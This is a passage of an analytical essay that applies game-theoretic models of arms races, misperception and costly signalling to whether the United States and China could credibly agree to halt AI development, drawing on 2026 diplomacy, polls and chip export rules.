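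In a study published in 1990, researchers also tested Plous's claim on a wider range of Australians, including federal parliamentarians and members of the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups. The respondents more often saw the relationship between the superpowers as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed from one another, but respondents often saw both superpowers as aggressive and did not think nuclear war unlikely.

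Two studies that included Australian parliamentarians support different conclusions. The questions may have differed, and opinions of the Soviet Union changed quickly in those years. The 1990 result shows that the perceptual dilemma was not obvious to informed outsiders, and it makes the estimates from the Australian Parliament and the Knesset less persuasive as independent support. It does not refute Plous, because outsiders judging by behaviour would have seen two countries building weapons and might reasonably have inferred that both wanted to win.

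### How far the surveys can be trusted

Politicians like to describe themselves as peaceful, so a senator who privately wanted American superiority might still rank mutual disarmament first on a questionnaire. If both sides did this but reported their suspicions of each other honestly, a survey would show a perceptual dilemma even though the real game was a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of leaders who prefer mutual disarmament would say so in a survey, and that 80 percent of those who prefer superiority would also claim to prefer disarmament. An observer who saw a 50 percent chance that a leader preferred disarmament should raise that estimate only to about 54 percent after the leader claims to prefer it.

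Respondents had little reason to hide a belief that the other superpower wanted to win, so the surveys are fairly good evidence that each side suspected the other. They are weaker evidence that the suspicion was mistaken, because that depends on what each side said about itself, and those answers are the least reliable.

The Soviet half of the 1985 study has another weakness. The people who stood in for Soviet leaders, however well informed, had not had to make those leaders' decisions or answer to their colleagues. Their answers were therefore outside estimates of Soviet preferences, and the study set out to examine how accurate such estimates are.

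The review of declarations partly answers these objections, since the declarations came from the two governments themselves and not from stand-ins. But a government can easily declare in public something it doesn't mean. The third-party estimates in the 1993 article avoid the problem of self-praise, but outsiders have to guess. Records of what leaders said when they did not expect the rival or the public to hear would be stronger evidence than either.

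Even a sincere preference may not become policy. Senators' views count for more than those of most legislators, because American treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but senators do not command nuclear forces. Other groups also influence what a state does. O'Neill describes a model by Brito and Intriligator with six players: the governments, electorates and military-industrial complexes of the two superpowers. The two military-industrial complexes cannot make a deal with each other directly, but each knows how to serve their common interest in more weapons. In such a game, the arms race could continue even if both governments wanted to disarm and understood each other perfectly. An AI race could work the same way if companies that profit from new systems had enough influence over both governments.

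Leaders may also not have thought in terms of these four outcomes at all. O'Neill found hardly any cases in which strategists had used game theory to reach their conclusions, although many writers believed it had shaped American nuclear strategy. The table of outcomes was a scholar's description of the arms race. A senator could rate mutual disarmament highly when a questionnaire listed it, but never have considered it a real possibility when voting on a weapons budget. The British memorandum of 1903 similarly left out the option of building no railways.

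Plous's work makes it plausible that the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma by the 1980s, but does not show that they were. Its method is more useful for studying AI than its result. Researchers would have to find out separately what each government wants and what it thinks the other wants, and they would need better evidence of a government's own preferences than its public statements.

### Misreading without biased reasoning

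Rivals can also misread each other when everyone reasons well from limited information. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet generation after generation. Each group is permanently either "bad" or "normal", and only its own members know which. Bad groups, like racing rivals, always choose conflict. Normal groups, like willing rivals, prefer peace if they are confident enough of the other side.

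When two people meet, a member of a willing group gets 1 if both keep the peace and 0 if both choose conflict. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings g, which lies between 0 and 1, and keeping the peace while the opponent attacks brings a loss of ℓ. This is an assurance game, and its trust threshold is

ℓ / (1 + ℓ − g).

For example, if g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, a willing player keeps the peace only if it thinks the other player is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

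Each person lives for two periods. In the first, a young member of one group meets an old member of the other and sees whether that person chose peace or conflict, but misperceives the choice with probability ε. In the second, the same person, now old, meets a young member of the other group. Their one memory from youth is the only evidence they have about that group's past conduct.

A single error can start a long conflict between two groups willing to keep the peace. Suppose an old member of one group keeps the peace, but a young opponent mistakes this for an attack. One period later, that opponent, now old, attacks out of fear. A young member of the first group sees this attack correctly and, when old, attacks in turn. The mistake has now produced real hostility, which later generations observe accurately.

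If the groups can't reassure each other, they escape conflict only when somebody mistakes an attack for a peaceful act. This happens with probability ε in each period, so a conflict lasts 1/ε periods on average, which is 10 periods at a 10 percent error rate and 50 at a 2 percent rate. Better observation makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes the conflicts they start last longer, because people see the resulting hostility more clearly.

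Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then let the older player send a private message before both sides act. Sending it reduces the sender's payoff by k. Racing players sometimes send it too, hoping to catch the other side off guard. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, racing players send it just often enough to keep the receiver exactly at its trust threshold, so the message works only some of the time.

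Sending the message has to reduce the sender's payoff by an amount within a certain range. Take g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1 again, and suppose that a willing player with an alarming memory sees a 40 percent chance that the other group is a racing one. If the reduction is more than 0.6, the message isn't worth sending. If it is less than 0.2, even a willing sender attacks after sending the message, and a receiver who foresaw this would have no reason to keep the peace. Between these values, the sender keeps the peace after sending the message, and the receiver responds peacefully more often when the reduction is larger.

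Without messages, two willing players always end up in conflict if the older one has an alarming memory. At a cost of 0.4, a willing receiver responds peacefully to a message about 83 percent of the time. If the older player sends the message 60 percent of the time, the chance of conflict falls from 100 to 50 percent.

The paper mainly concludes that costly private reassurance makes conflicts less frequent but not shorter. It also concludes that willing players send reassurance only after an alarming memory, when they most need it. Both conclusions are less certain than the finding that reassurance can prevent some conflicts.

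The claim that only alarmed players send reassurance seems to rest on a reversed inequality. In the example, the alarmed player expects a benefit of 0.4 from the message, which exactly offsets what it loses by sending it. A player with a calm memory might put the chance of facing a racing group at only 20 percent. Its message is more likely to reach somebody who can respond to it, so by the same formula its expected benefit is about 0.53. That player therefore has a stronger reason to send the message than the alarmed player does, but in the paper's proof its reason is weaker.

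The proof about duration assumes that conflict still breaks out only when costs are low, and that senders then attack regardless of what they have said. But in the example, where the cost is higher, half of the dangerous meetings still lead to conflict. Later generations could keep sending messages at that cost, and some of those messages should end the conflict early. The model therefore gives little reason to think that private reassurance is useless once two rivals distrust each other.

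### When a reassurance becomes public

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also consider costly messages that sometimes leak, so that later generations learn that one side tried to make peace and how the attempt ended. A public success can create a "peace trap", in which everybody expects peace from then on and so keeps it. A public failure can create a "conflict trap", in which everybody expects hostility and nobody believes further messages. Either trap can occur under the same payoffs and leak probability, depending on how people expect others to interpret the leaked attempt.

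Leaked failures can also prolong existing conflicts, because receivers become less willing to respond to new messages. The paper therefore recommends private channels unless the public is likely to treat one success as a reason for lasting trust. For example, if two governments held private talks on jointly shutting down their AI systems and the talks failed over monitoring, news of the attempt could make the next one harder, even if both governments had been willing to shut down.

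Free messages carry no information in the basic model, because every sender, willing or racing, does better when the receiver holds back and so would send whichever message was most likely to achieve this. Baliga and Sjöström reached a more hopeful conclusion about talks between states, but in their model both sides have private information and both can speak. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov note that a reply from the receiver could make free messages useful in their model too. They also argue that even a tiny cost of sending a message could make it useful, if the cost were higher for racing senders than for willing ones who have had a calm experience.

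Each player in this model remembers one event, whereas governments keep archives and run intelligence services. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov expect their main results to hold if players remember more, but they do not work out that case. A government with a long record of its rival's behaviour could more easily dismiss a single false alarm. But if much of that record showed real hostility, the government would also be slower to notice that the rival had changed.

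## Do the United States and China misread each other about stopping AI?

Plous studied the nuclear arms race by comparing what each superpower wanted with what the other thought it wanted. Nobody appears to have published a similar survey on AI, in which American and Chinese officials or legislators say both what they would prefer and what they think the other side would prefer. The evidence from 2026 is opinion polls, official statements, accusations and government decisions. A researcher has to keep these apart, because a government that accuses its rival of wanting to win shows what it suspects, but very little about what the rival wants.

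### What each side says it wants

Most Americans seem to favour caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until those conditions are met, and two of the paper's authors belong to it. However, the paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. About 60 percent of people polled supported the institute's call that year for a six-month pause.

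Concern has not faded since. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an article by a scholar of technology and international relations, cites recent polling in which about eight in ten Americans worried about security threats from unchecked AI. Large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation.

People can have different reasons for agreeing that superintelligence should wait. Someone who wants both countries to stop would agree, and so would someone who wants the United States to build it first, but safely. The finding also doesn't show what Americans would want if China carried on. We therefore can't tell from it whether they prefer a joint halt to a one-sided American lead, the preference that distinguishes a rival willing to stop from one that would keep racing.

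There is no known comparable poll of people in China. Such a poll would be hard to interpret because respondents might hesitate to contradict their government.

President Trump has mostly argued against slowing down. On 13 September 2026 he accepted that AI needed some regulation, but worried about giving up the American lead over China and thought winning would itself help with the risks, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day later he said calls for his administration to slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy", KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The following week he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Business Standard.

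His tone was milder in November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" and describes him as open to working with Democrats on safeguards. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully.

Reports of that speech differ on one important word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has Trump opposing "globalist regulation", and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also has "globalist". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has him opposing "robust regulation" instead. Only the "globalist" version would leave room for strict American rules. Trump added that the United States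 would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI.

Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping later that day. He told NBC that they had both thought some limits on AI would be good, at least minimal ones (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed the definition.

Xi has been more consistent. 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026) reports that in the summer he said AI must always remain under human control and supported laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to the official Chinese account of his White House visit on 24 September, carried in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and said that each should develop its own strengths and not guard against the other.

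In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times, according to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the official account by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

Xi's request goes further than anything Trump has offered in public, but it isn't a request to stop AI. A government can want people to stay in charge of AI and still want to build as much of it as possible. Xi's wish that the countries stop guarding against each other suggests that he wants both, since the United States guards against China mainly by restricting the sale of advanced chips, and lifting those restrictions would speed up Chinese AI development.

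In September, China's foreign ministry was asked about a new essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, calling for an AI slowdown. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and wanted to keep the chip restrictions. KPBS reported that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance."

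Guo attacked the essay's tone and its hostility to China but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Because Amodei had tied his proposal to the chip restrictions, Guo's remarks don't show how the ministry would answer a proposal without them.

### What each side says about the other

In an interview with CBS in early November, Trump opposed any rules that would drop the United States to a distant second place. He argued that if Americans did not have AI, the Chinese would, and added that China had no guardrails, as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported.

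Since August 2023, China's regulations on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, have required companies to register many of the services they offer to the public and to assess their security. Yicai reported in September 2026 that two more services in Shanghai had completed registration.

If "guardrails" means any legal restriction, Trump was wrong. But he may have meant limits on how powerful a system a company can train, and registering public services doesn't limit that. An American official could know the Chinese rules well and still expect Chinese companies to keep training stronger systems.

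*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this case against a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba. The Chinese company's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. The plan is good evidence of what Alibaba wants, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop, just as an American company's training run is weak evidence of what Washington would do.

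Trump's account of China has also varied. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet Xi had supported new laws and monitoring in his summer speech. The same month, Trump suggested that people who attacked AI were helping those who didn't want it to happen, possibly including China. These remarks imply that China accepts no limits itself and gains when Americans adopt them, as a rival in a race would.

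Other American officials also describe China as a threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

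Chinese descriptions of American aims are similar. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that hid an attempt to contain China behind talk of safety. A senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. After the Shenzhen meeting, Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said the meeting would not change the American decision to compete with China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes him warning against "excessive illusions".

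Chinese commentators reacted to Amodei's essay by treating an American company's proposal for joint restraint as a trick. Their reaction resembles the misreading that Jervis described, in which observers explain away a rival's friendly acts. But the essay also recommended keeping China behind, so the offer was not purely friendly.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the problem as shared by both countries. Xiao argues that talk of an AI "race" encourages policymakers to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive. It also makes cooperation look like giving up an advantage, which makes it politically difficult for leaders to propose and hard for their rivals to believe. This is close to Jervis's spiral. The essay explains how two governments could misread each other, but gives no cases in which leaders were wrong about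 what the other side wanted.

Public accusations are less reliable than the survey answers Plous collected, because the accusers often have something to gain. An American president who opposes regulation has a reason to describe China as unrestrained, and Chinese officials who want more chips have a reason to describe the United States as a monopolist. Each side probably suspects the other, but its leaders may be less certain than they sound.

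### What the two governments did in 2026

The year's talks began in May, when Trump visited Beijing. On his way home he told reporters that the two countries might work together on limits for AI, according to Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех*. Bessent said that the United States could seek agreements because American companies were winning. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups such as criminals or terrorists. Such a protocol would let both governments keep building AI.

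At earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024, American officials wanted to discuss the risks of AI, while Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift its chip restrictions. The two governments held no further AI talks under the Biden administration.

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The dialogue's official name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", can mislead because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Both governments confirmed the agreement on the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't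 clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Xiao points out that a malfunctioning AI system may look like one carrying out an attack, and that AI acts so quickly that governments have little time to tell which it is. A call from the other side could clear this up, and it would help two governments that both meant to keep racing as much as two that wanted to stop.

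The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent told an American audience he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between them. Exchanging testing methods could help with a later agreement, because the two governments would find it easier to agree on when to stop if they measured danger in the same way, but Bessent's speech did not propose a stopping point.

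Less than a week later, the American government tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies could already rent computing power from data centres in other countries, even where American rules prevented them from buying the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the new rule restricts this:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
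- The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already has, if the centre later begins to rent out their power in this way.
- Shipments of certain advanced computing equipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences.
- Exporters have to keep records of how data centres check who their customers are.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its announcement described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department, the Treasury, therefore helped to write the restrictions while he was preparing the dialogue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sees this wording as a sign that officials had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A spying scandal involving Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, had encouraged members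 of Congress who wanted stricter controls.

The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to 杨 and 王, Trump proposed closer cooperation in several fields, including "super intelligence", and the two sides agreed to write an action plan for stable relations. This version of Trump's words comes from the Chinese account, as the United States had not published its own by the next day. The details of the incident channel were still undecided on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

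Bessent later described a more specific commitment, saying on 20 November that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no written statement from the talks that contained this agreement. Even if it were written down, the agreement would govern how armed forces use AI systems and would not require either country to switch any off.

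The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In the year's diplomacy through late November, neither government publicly committed to halting the training or running of any AI system.

### Why the same act supports two readings

A willing rival and a racing one could each have taken every one of these steps.

| Act | Why a willing rival might do it | Why a racing rival might do it |
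|---|---|---|
| American chip rule | To gain time and protection while it doubts the other side | To protect a lead that it intends to use |
| Chinese effort to make its own chips | To avoid depending on a supplier that may cut it off | To remove the main limit on its progress |
| Incident channel | To begin managing a shared danger | To avoid an accidental war while it races |
| Warm welcome in Shenzhen | To build trust for larger agreements | To discourage further chip controls |

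The chip rule is the hardest of these to interpret. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* implies that if the rule widens the American lead, it could make Washington more willing to stop and Beijing less willing. Bessent's remark in May fits the prediction about Washington, since he thought the United States could negotiate because it was ahead. In the Geneva talks, Chinese officials wanted to discuss their access to chips before anything else, which fits the prediction about Beijing.

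To Beijing, the rule is also a poor guide to what Trump himself wants. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials realised that divisions within the American administration were behind the latest controls. If she is right, they attributed the rule to an internal argument, not just American hostility, and tried to influence American policy.

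She also thought this gave Beijing a reason to be friendly to Trump, who might restrain the officials who wanted more controls. That motive would explain the warm welcome even if the two governments shared no concern about AI. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule in the same week, so the friendliness did not mean Beijing accepted it. Trump had his own reasons to be friendly. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that a farm deal would help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses.

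A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little acts of this kind reveal. Suppose a Chinese analyst sees an even chance that the United States would stop if China did. If 90 percent of governments willing to stop and 80 percent of those that would keep racing would agree to an incident channel, the September agreement should raise the analyst's estimate from 50 to about 53 percent. If 60 percent of willing governments and 90 percent of racing ones would tighten chip controls, the November rule should then lower it to about 43 percent. Together, two of the most important events of the year would move the estimate only about seven points from where it started.

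### A misreading or a real wish to win?

A perceptual dilemma requires that both sides prefer a joint halt and that each is suspicious of the other. The public record contains a good deal of evidence that the United States and China are suspicious of each other, but very little that both prefer a joint halt.

Trump's statements fit a government that wants to race better than one that is willing to stop if China does. He said in September that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax", and a government that sees so little danger in AI has little reason to stop, even if its rival does. He has also warned that China will have AI if the United States does not. A government that was willing to stop but afraid that China would not might say the same. But it would also have reason to say that it would stop if China did, and Trump did not say this in any of these statements.

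If Trump means what he says, Chinese experts who think his administration wants to win are right. Then better communication would not produce a joint halt, because Washington's preferences would be the obstacle. Trump could still be bluffing or speaking to voters, and his milder words in November leave some room for doubt.

The Chinese government's preferences are harder to judge. Its statements are equally consistent with being willing to accept a joint halt, wanting to keep developing AI under firm control, or talking about safety partly to obtain chips. Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong if he meant that it has no rules at all. But correcting that claim would not show that China wants to stop, and he might still be right that it would continue.

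American preferences could also change. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Her appeal is far from national policy, but her party won control of Congress in the midterm elections, and the new members take office in January. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects Democrats to also press for stricter chip controls. A more cautious United States might restrict China's access to chips even further, and observers in Beijing could easily mistake its caution for a stronger wish to win.

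## What makes a signal of restraint believable?

Either a rival willing to switch off AI or one that was racing could have done most of what the American and Chinese governments did in 2026, so each side could learn little about the other from it. A plain promise to switch off AI is uninformative for the same reason. In the earlier example of a state with little fear of losing control (C = 0.5), racing is worth 0.53 if the other side pauses but only 0.35 if the other side races too, so that state has good reason to promise a pause it does not intend to make.

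Rivals who nearly trust each other can still use promises to agree on a date and on exactly what to switch off. But a government that seriously doubts its rival needs to see it do something that a state racing to build AI would be less likely to do.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The likelihood ratio measures how much an action should change an observer's estimate of whether a state is willing. It is the probability that a willing state would take the action, divided by the probability that a racing state would. If 80 percent of willing states and 20 percent of racing states would take it, the ratio is 4. If both kinds of state are equally likely to make a promise, the ratio is 1, and the promise should not change the observer's estimate.

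Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which here means the probability that the rival is willing divided by the probability that it is racing:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a government sees only a 10 percent chance that its rival is willing, which is odds of about 0.11, and assumes for now that a willing rival would certainly stop. With the earlier payoffs for σ = 0.2 and C = 1.5, the government's trust threshold is about 0.30, or odds of about 0.43. To persuade it, the rival has to do something that a willing state would be about four times as likely to do as a racing one. With C = 2 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.79, or odds of about 3.8, so the act has to be about 34 times as likely from a willing state.

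| Chance that the rival is willing, before any signal | Ratio needed for a threshold of 0.30 | Ratio needed for a threshold of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 34 |
| 30% | No signal needed | 8.8 |
| 50% | No signal needed | 3.8 |
| 70% | No signal needed | 1.6 |

Few acts could have a ratio of 34, because even if every willing state took the act, no more than about 3 percent of racing states could copy it. A ratio of 4 is much easier to reach, since it allows up to one in four racing states to copy the act.

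Weak signals add up slowly. With the invented figures used earlier for the incident channel (90 percent of willing states and 80 percent of racing states would agree to one), the ratio is only 1.125. A government would need to see about 12 acts of that strength to reach a ratio of 4, and about 30 to reach 34. These counts assume that each act is independent evidence. A racing government that had decided to look cooperative might perform all 30 acts, in which case the later ones would provide almost no further evidence.

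A rival's own fears raise the requirement further. If only 90 percent of willing rivals would trust the first government enough to stop, the ratio needed to meet the higher threshold rises from 34 to about 65.

### Starting with a smaller stake

Kydd's 2000 article and 2005 book model how two states that distrust each other might find an act that only a willing state would take. In the version Yoder and Haynes describe, two states interact over two rounds. Each is either willing or racing and knows only its own type. In each round, both decide simultaneously whether to cooperate. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises its estimate of the other's type. For AI, the first round could be about a three-month halt to one kind of training and the second about a full shutdown.

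Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs for the second round:

| Outcome for one state | Willing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates alone | −1 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, the stakes in the first round relative to the second. Being exploited hurts both types equally, but only a racing state loses something by not exploiting the other side.

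With high trust and a small first stake, both types cooperate in the first round and the racing state betrays its rival in the second, so first-round cooperation reveals nothing about a state's type. With low trust and a large first stake, neither type risks cooperating. If trust and the first stake are both low, willing states cooperate and racing states sometimes copy them, so the signal is only partly believable. For a range of stakes between these extremes, willing states cooperate and racing states do not. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because each state's behaviour shows which type it is.

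The limits of the range follow from the payoffs. Let t be the probability each state assigns to the other being willing. A racing state that copies a willing one gives up α in the first round, whatever its rival does. In return, it gets a chance t of exploiting a trusting rival in the second round, and exploiting that rival is worth 2. So it will not copy if α is above 2t.

Compared with holding back, a willing state that cooperates first gains α if its rival also cooperates and loses α if it does not. Cooperating first also gives the state a probability t of full cooperation later, which is worth 2. When t is below one half, the state is ready to go first as long as α is below 2t/(1 − 2t).

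| Chance that the other side is willing | Smallest first stake that racing states won't copy | Largest first stake that willing states accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The range of workable first steps narrows as trust falls but never quite disappears, so Kydd concluded that two willing states can find a way to reassure each other however much mistrust they start with. But at 5 percent trust, the two governments would have to choose a first step worth between 10 and 11 percent of the main issue, and nobody can measure the stakes of a partial AI halt that finely.

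The result depends on Kydd's condition that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. If both types were equally willing to take the first step, a rival could not tell them apart, whatever the stakes.

Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, doubt that suitable stakes exist. They argue that a step safe enough for a frightened state to take is also one that a hostile state would be willing to copy. In the model, this holds for very small and very large first steps, but not for those in between. The model also has another stable outcome, in which nobody cooperates at any level of trust. Kydd sets it aside, arguing that states willing to cooperate and with enough trust would not choose it when a better outcome is available. Experiments can test whether people reach the better outcome.

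### What being believed is worth

We can do a similar calculation with the AI payoffs used earlier, which come from the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. For the two equal rivals with σ = 0.2, we first assume that sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff by the same fixed amount for both types.

| | Willing (C = 1.5) | Racing (C = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if nobody is persuaded and both race | 0.20 | 0.35 |
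| Payoff if a willing rival believes the signal and pauses | 0.50, from pausing too | 0.53, from racing alone |
| Gain from being believed | 0.30 | 0.18 |

A signal can persuade only a willing rival, because a racing one continues regardless. If each side thinks the other is willing with probability t, a willing state expects to gain about 0.30t from the signal and a racing state about 0.18t. If sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff by an amount between these two figures, only a willing state benefits overall from sending it.

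Mistrust also narrows this range. If each side thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is willing, the signal's cost must lie between about 0.09 and 0.15. If each thinks the chance is 10 percent, the cost must lie between about 0.018 and 0.030. A deeply suspicious state has little reason to send a high-cost signal when it will probably reach a rival that cannot respond to it.

When a racing state can imitate a signal while giving up much less than a willing state, there can be no level of sacrifice that distinguishes the two. Suppose the signal is to open certain data centres to foreign inspectors. A racing state with a hidden data centre elsewhere gives up less by doing this than a state with nothing to hide. In this example, if the racing state gives up less than about 59 percent of what the willing state does, it will find it worthwhile to copy even the most demanding signal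 that a willing state would send.

The receiver's response also affects how much a racing state will give up to appear restrained. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes a model in which a receiver that readily rewards cooperation gives hostile senders a strong reason to cooperate too, so cooperation is a weaker sign of good intentions. A less generous receiver learns more but loses short-term cooperation it could have had even with hostile states. A government that answered every small AI pause with one of its own might therefore get many pauses but learn little about why its rival paused.

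A trial pause can distinguish a willing state from a racing one better than a fixed cost can, because in this example a racing state loses more by pausing. If its rival races on, a willing state loses only about 0.03 by pausing, while a racing state loses about 0.08. The willing state worries more about losing control, so it sees more value in slowing down, even alone.

Suppose the trial pause matters half as much as the main decision, and each side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is willing. By pausing first, the willing state loses about 0.011 on average and can expect to gain 0.030 later. The racing state loses about 0.037 and can expect to gain 0.018, so only the willing state has a good reason to go first.

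This holds for a pause because a state that pauses could still win the race. In a lasting shutdown, as worked out earlier, a state that stops alone cannot win and remains exposed to its rival's system. It then loses 0.425 whichever type it is. If the willing state considers losing control three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), and a joint shutdown is worth 0.50, then at 10 percent trust only a trial worth between about 10 and 14 percent of the full shutdown would separate the two types. A government would have far less room for error in choosing a trial shutdown than in choosing a trial pause.

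### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a cost that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters to whom they made a promise. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these methods differ both in whether the state bears the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on what it does next. Two more combinations are possible, which he calls installment costs and reducible costs.

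| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example for a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | A government scraps a half-trained AI system and loses the money it spent |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | A government signs a binding ten-year contract to fund international inspectors |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A president promises voters that certain systems will stay off and would pay politically for restarting them |
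| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A government deposits a large sum abroad and gets it back if the systems stay off |

Real signals often combine several kinds of cost. Scrapping a half-trained system wastes money, and the state would also need longer to catch up if it changed its mind. An inspection centre involves a sunk cost to build and an installment cost to staff for years. Quek gives the example of a foreign nuclear base, which a state pays once to build and then keeps paying to maintain.

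Installment costs have two weaknesses. People tend to give less weight to distant payments than to immediate ones, and the government may stop paying. It might therefore need a second commitment to make the first believable, such as a penalty for failing to fund the inspectors.

Quek's examples concern threats. A state that builds bomb shelters spends money immediately but would lose fewer people in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. A state trying to reassure a rival instead needs a signal whose initial expense it recovers if it holds back.

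Sinking costs and tying hands also serve different purposes. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the distinction between signalling and commitment. A sunk cost doesn't change what a state will want to do later, so it can help only by revealing what the state already wants. A penalty for breaking a promise does change the later choice, so it might restrain even a state that would much rather race.

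Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and sent a signal of one kind, at no cost, a low cost or a high cost. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Cost of the signal | Sunk | Tied hands | Installment | Reducible |
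|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| Low | 2.99 | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| High | 4.27 | 4.91 | 4.35 | 4.95 |

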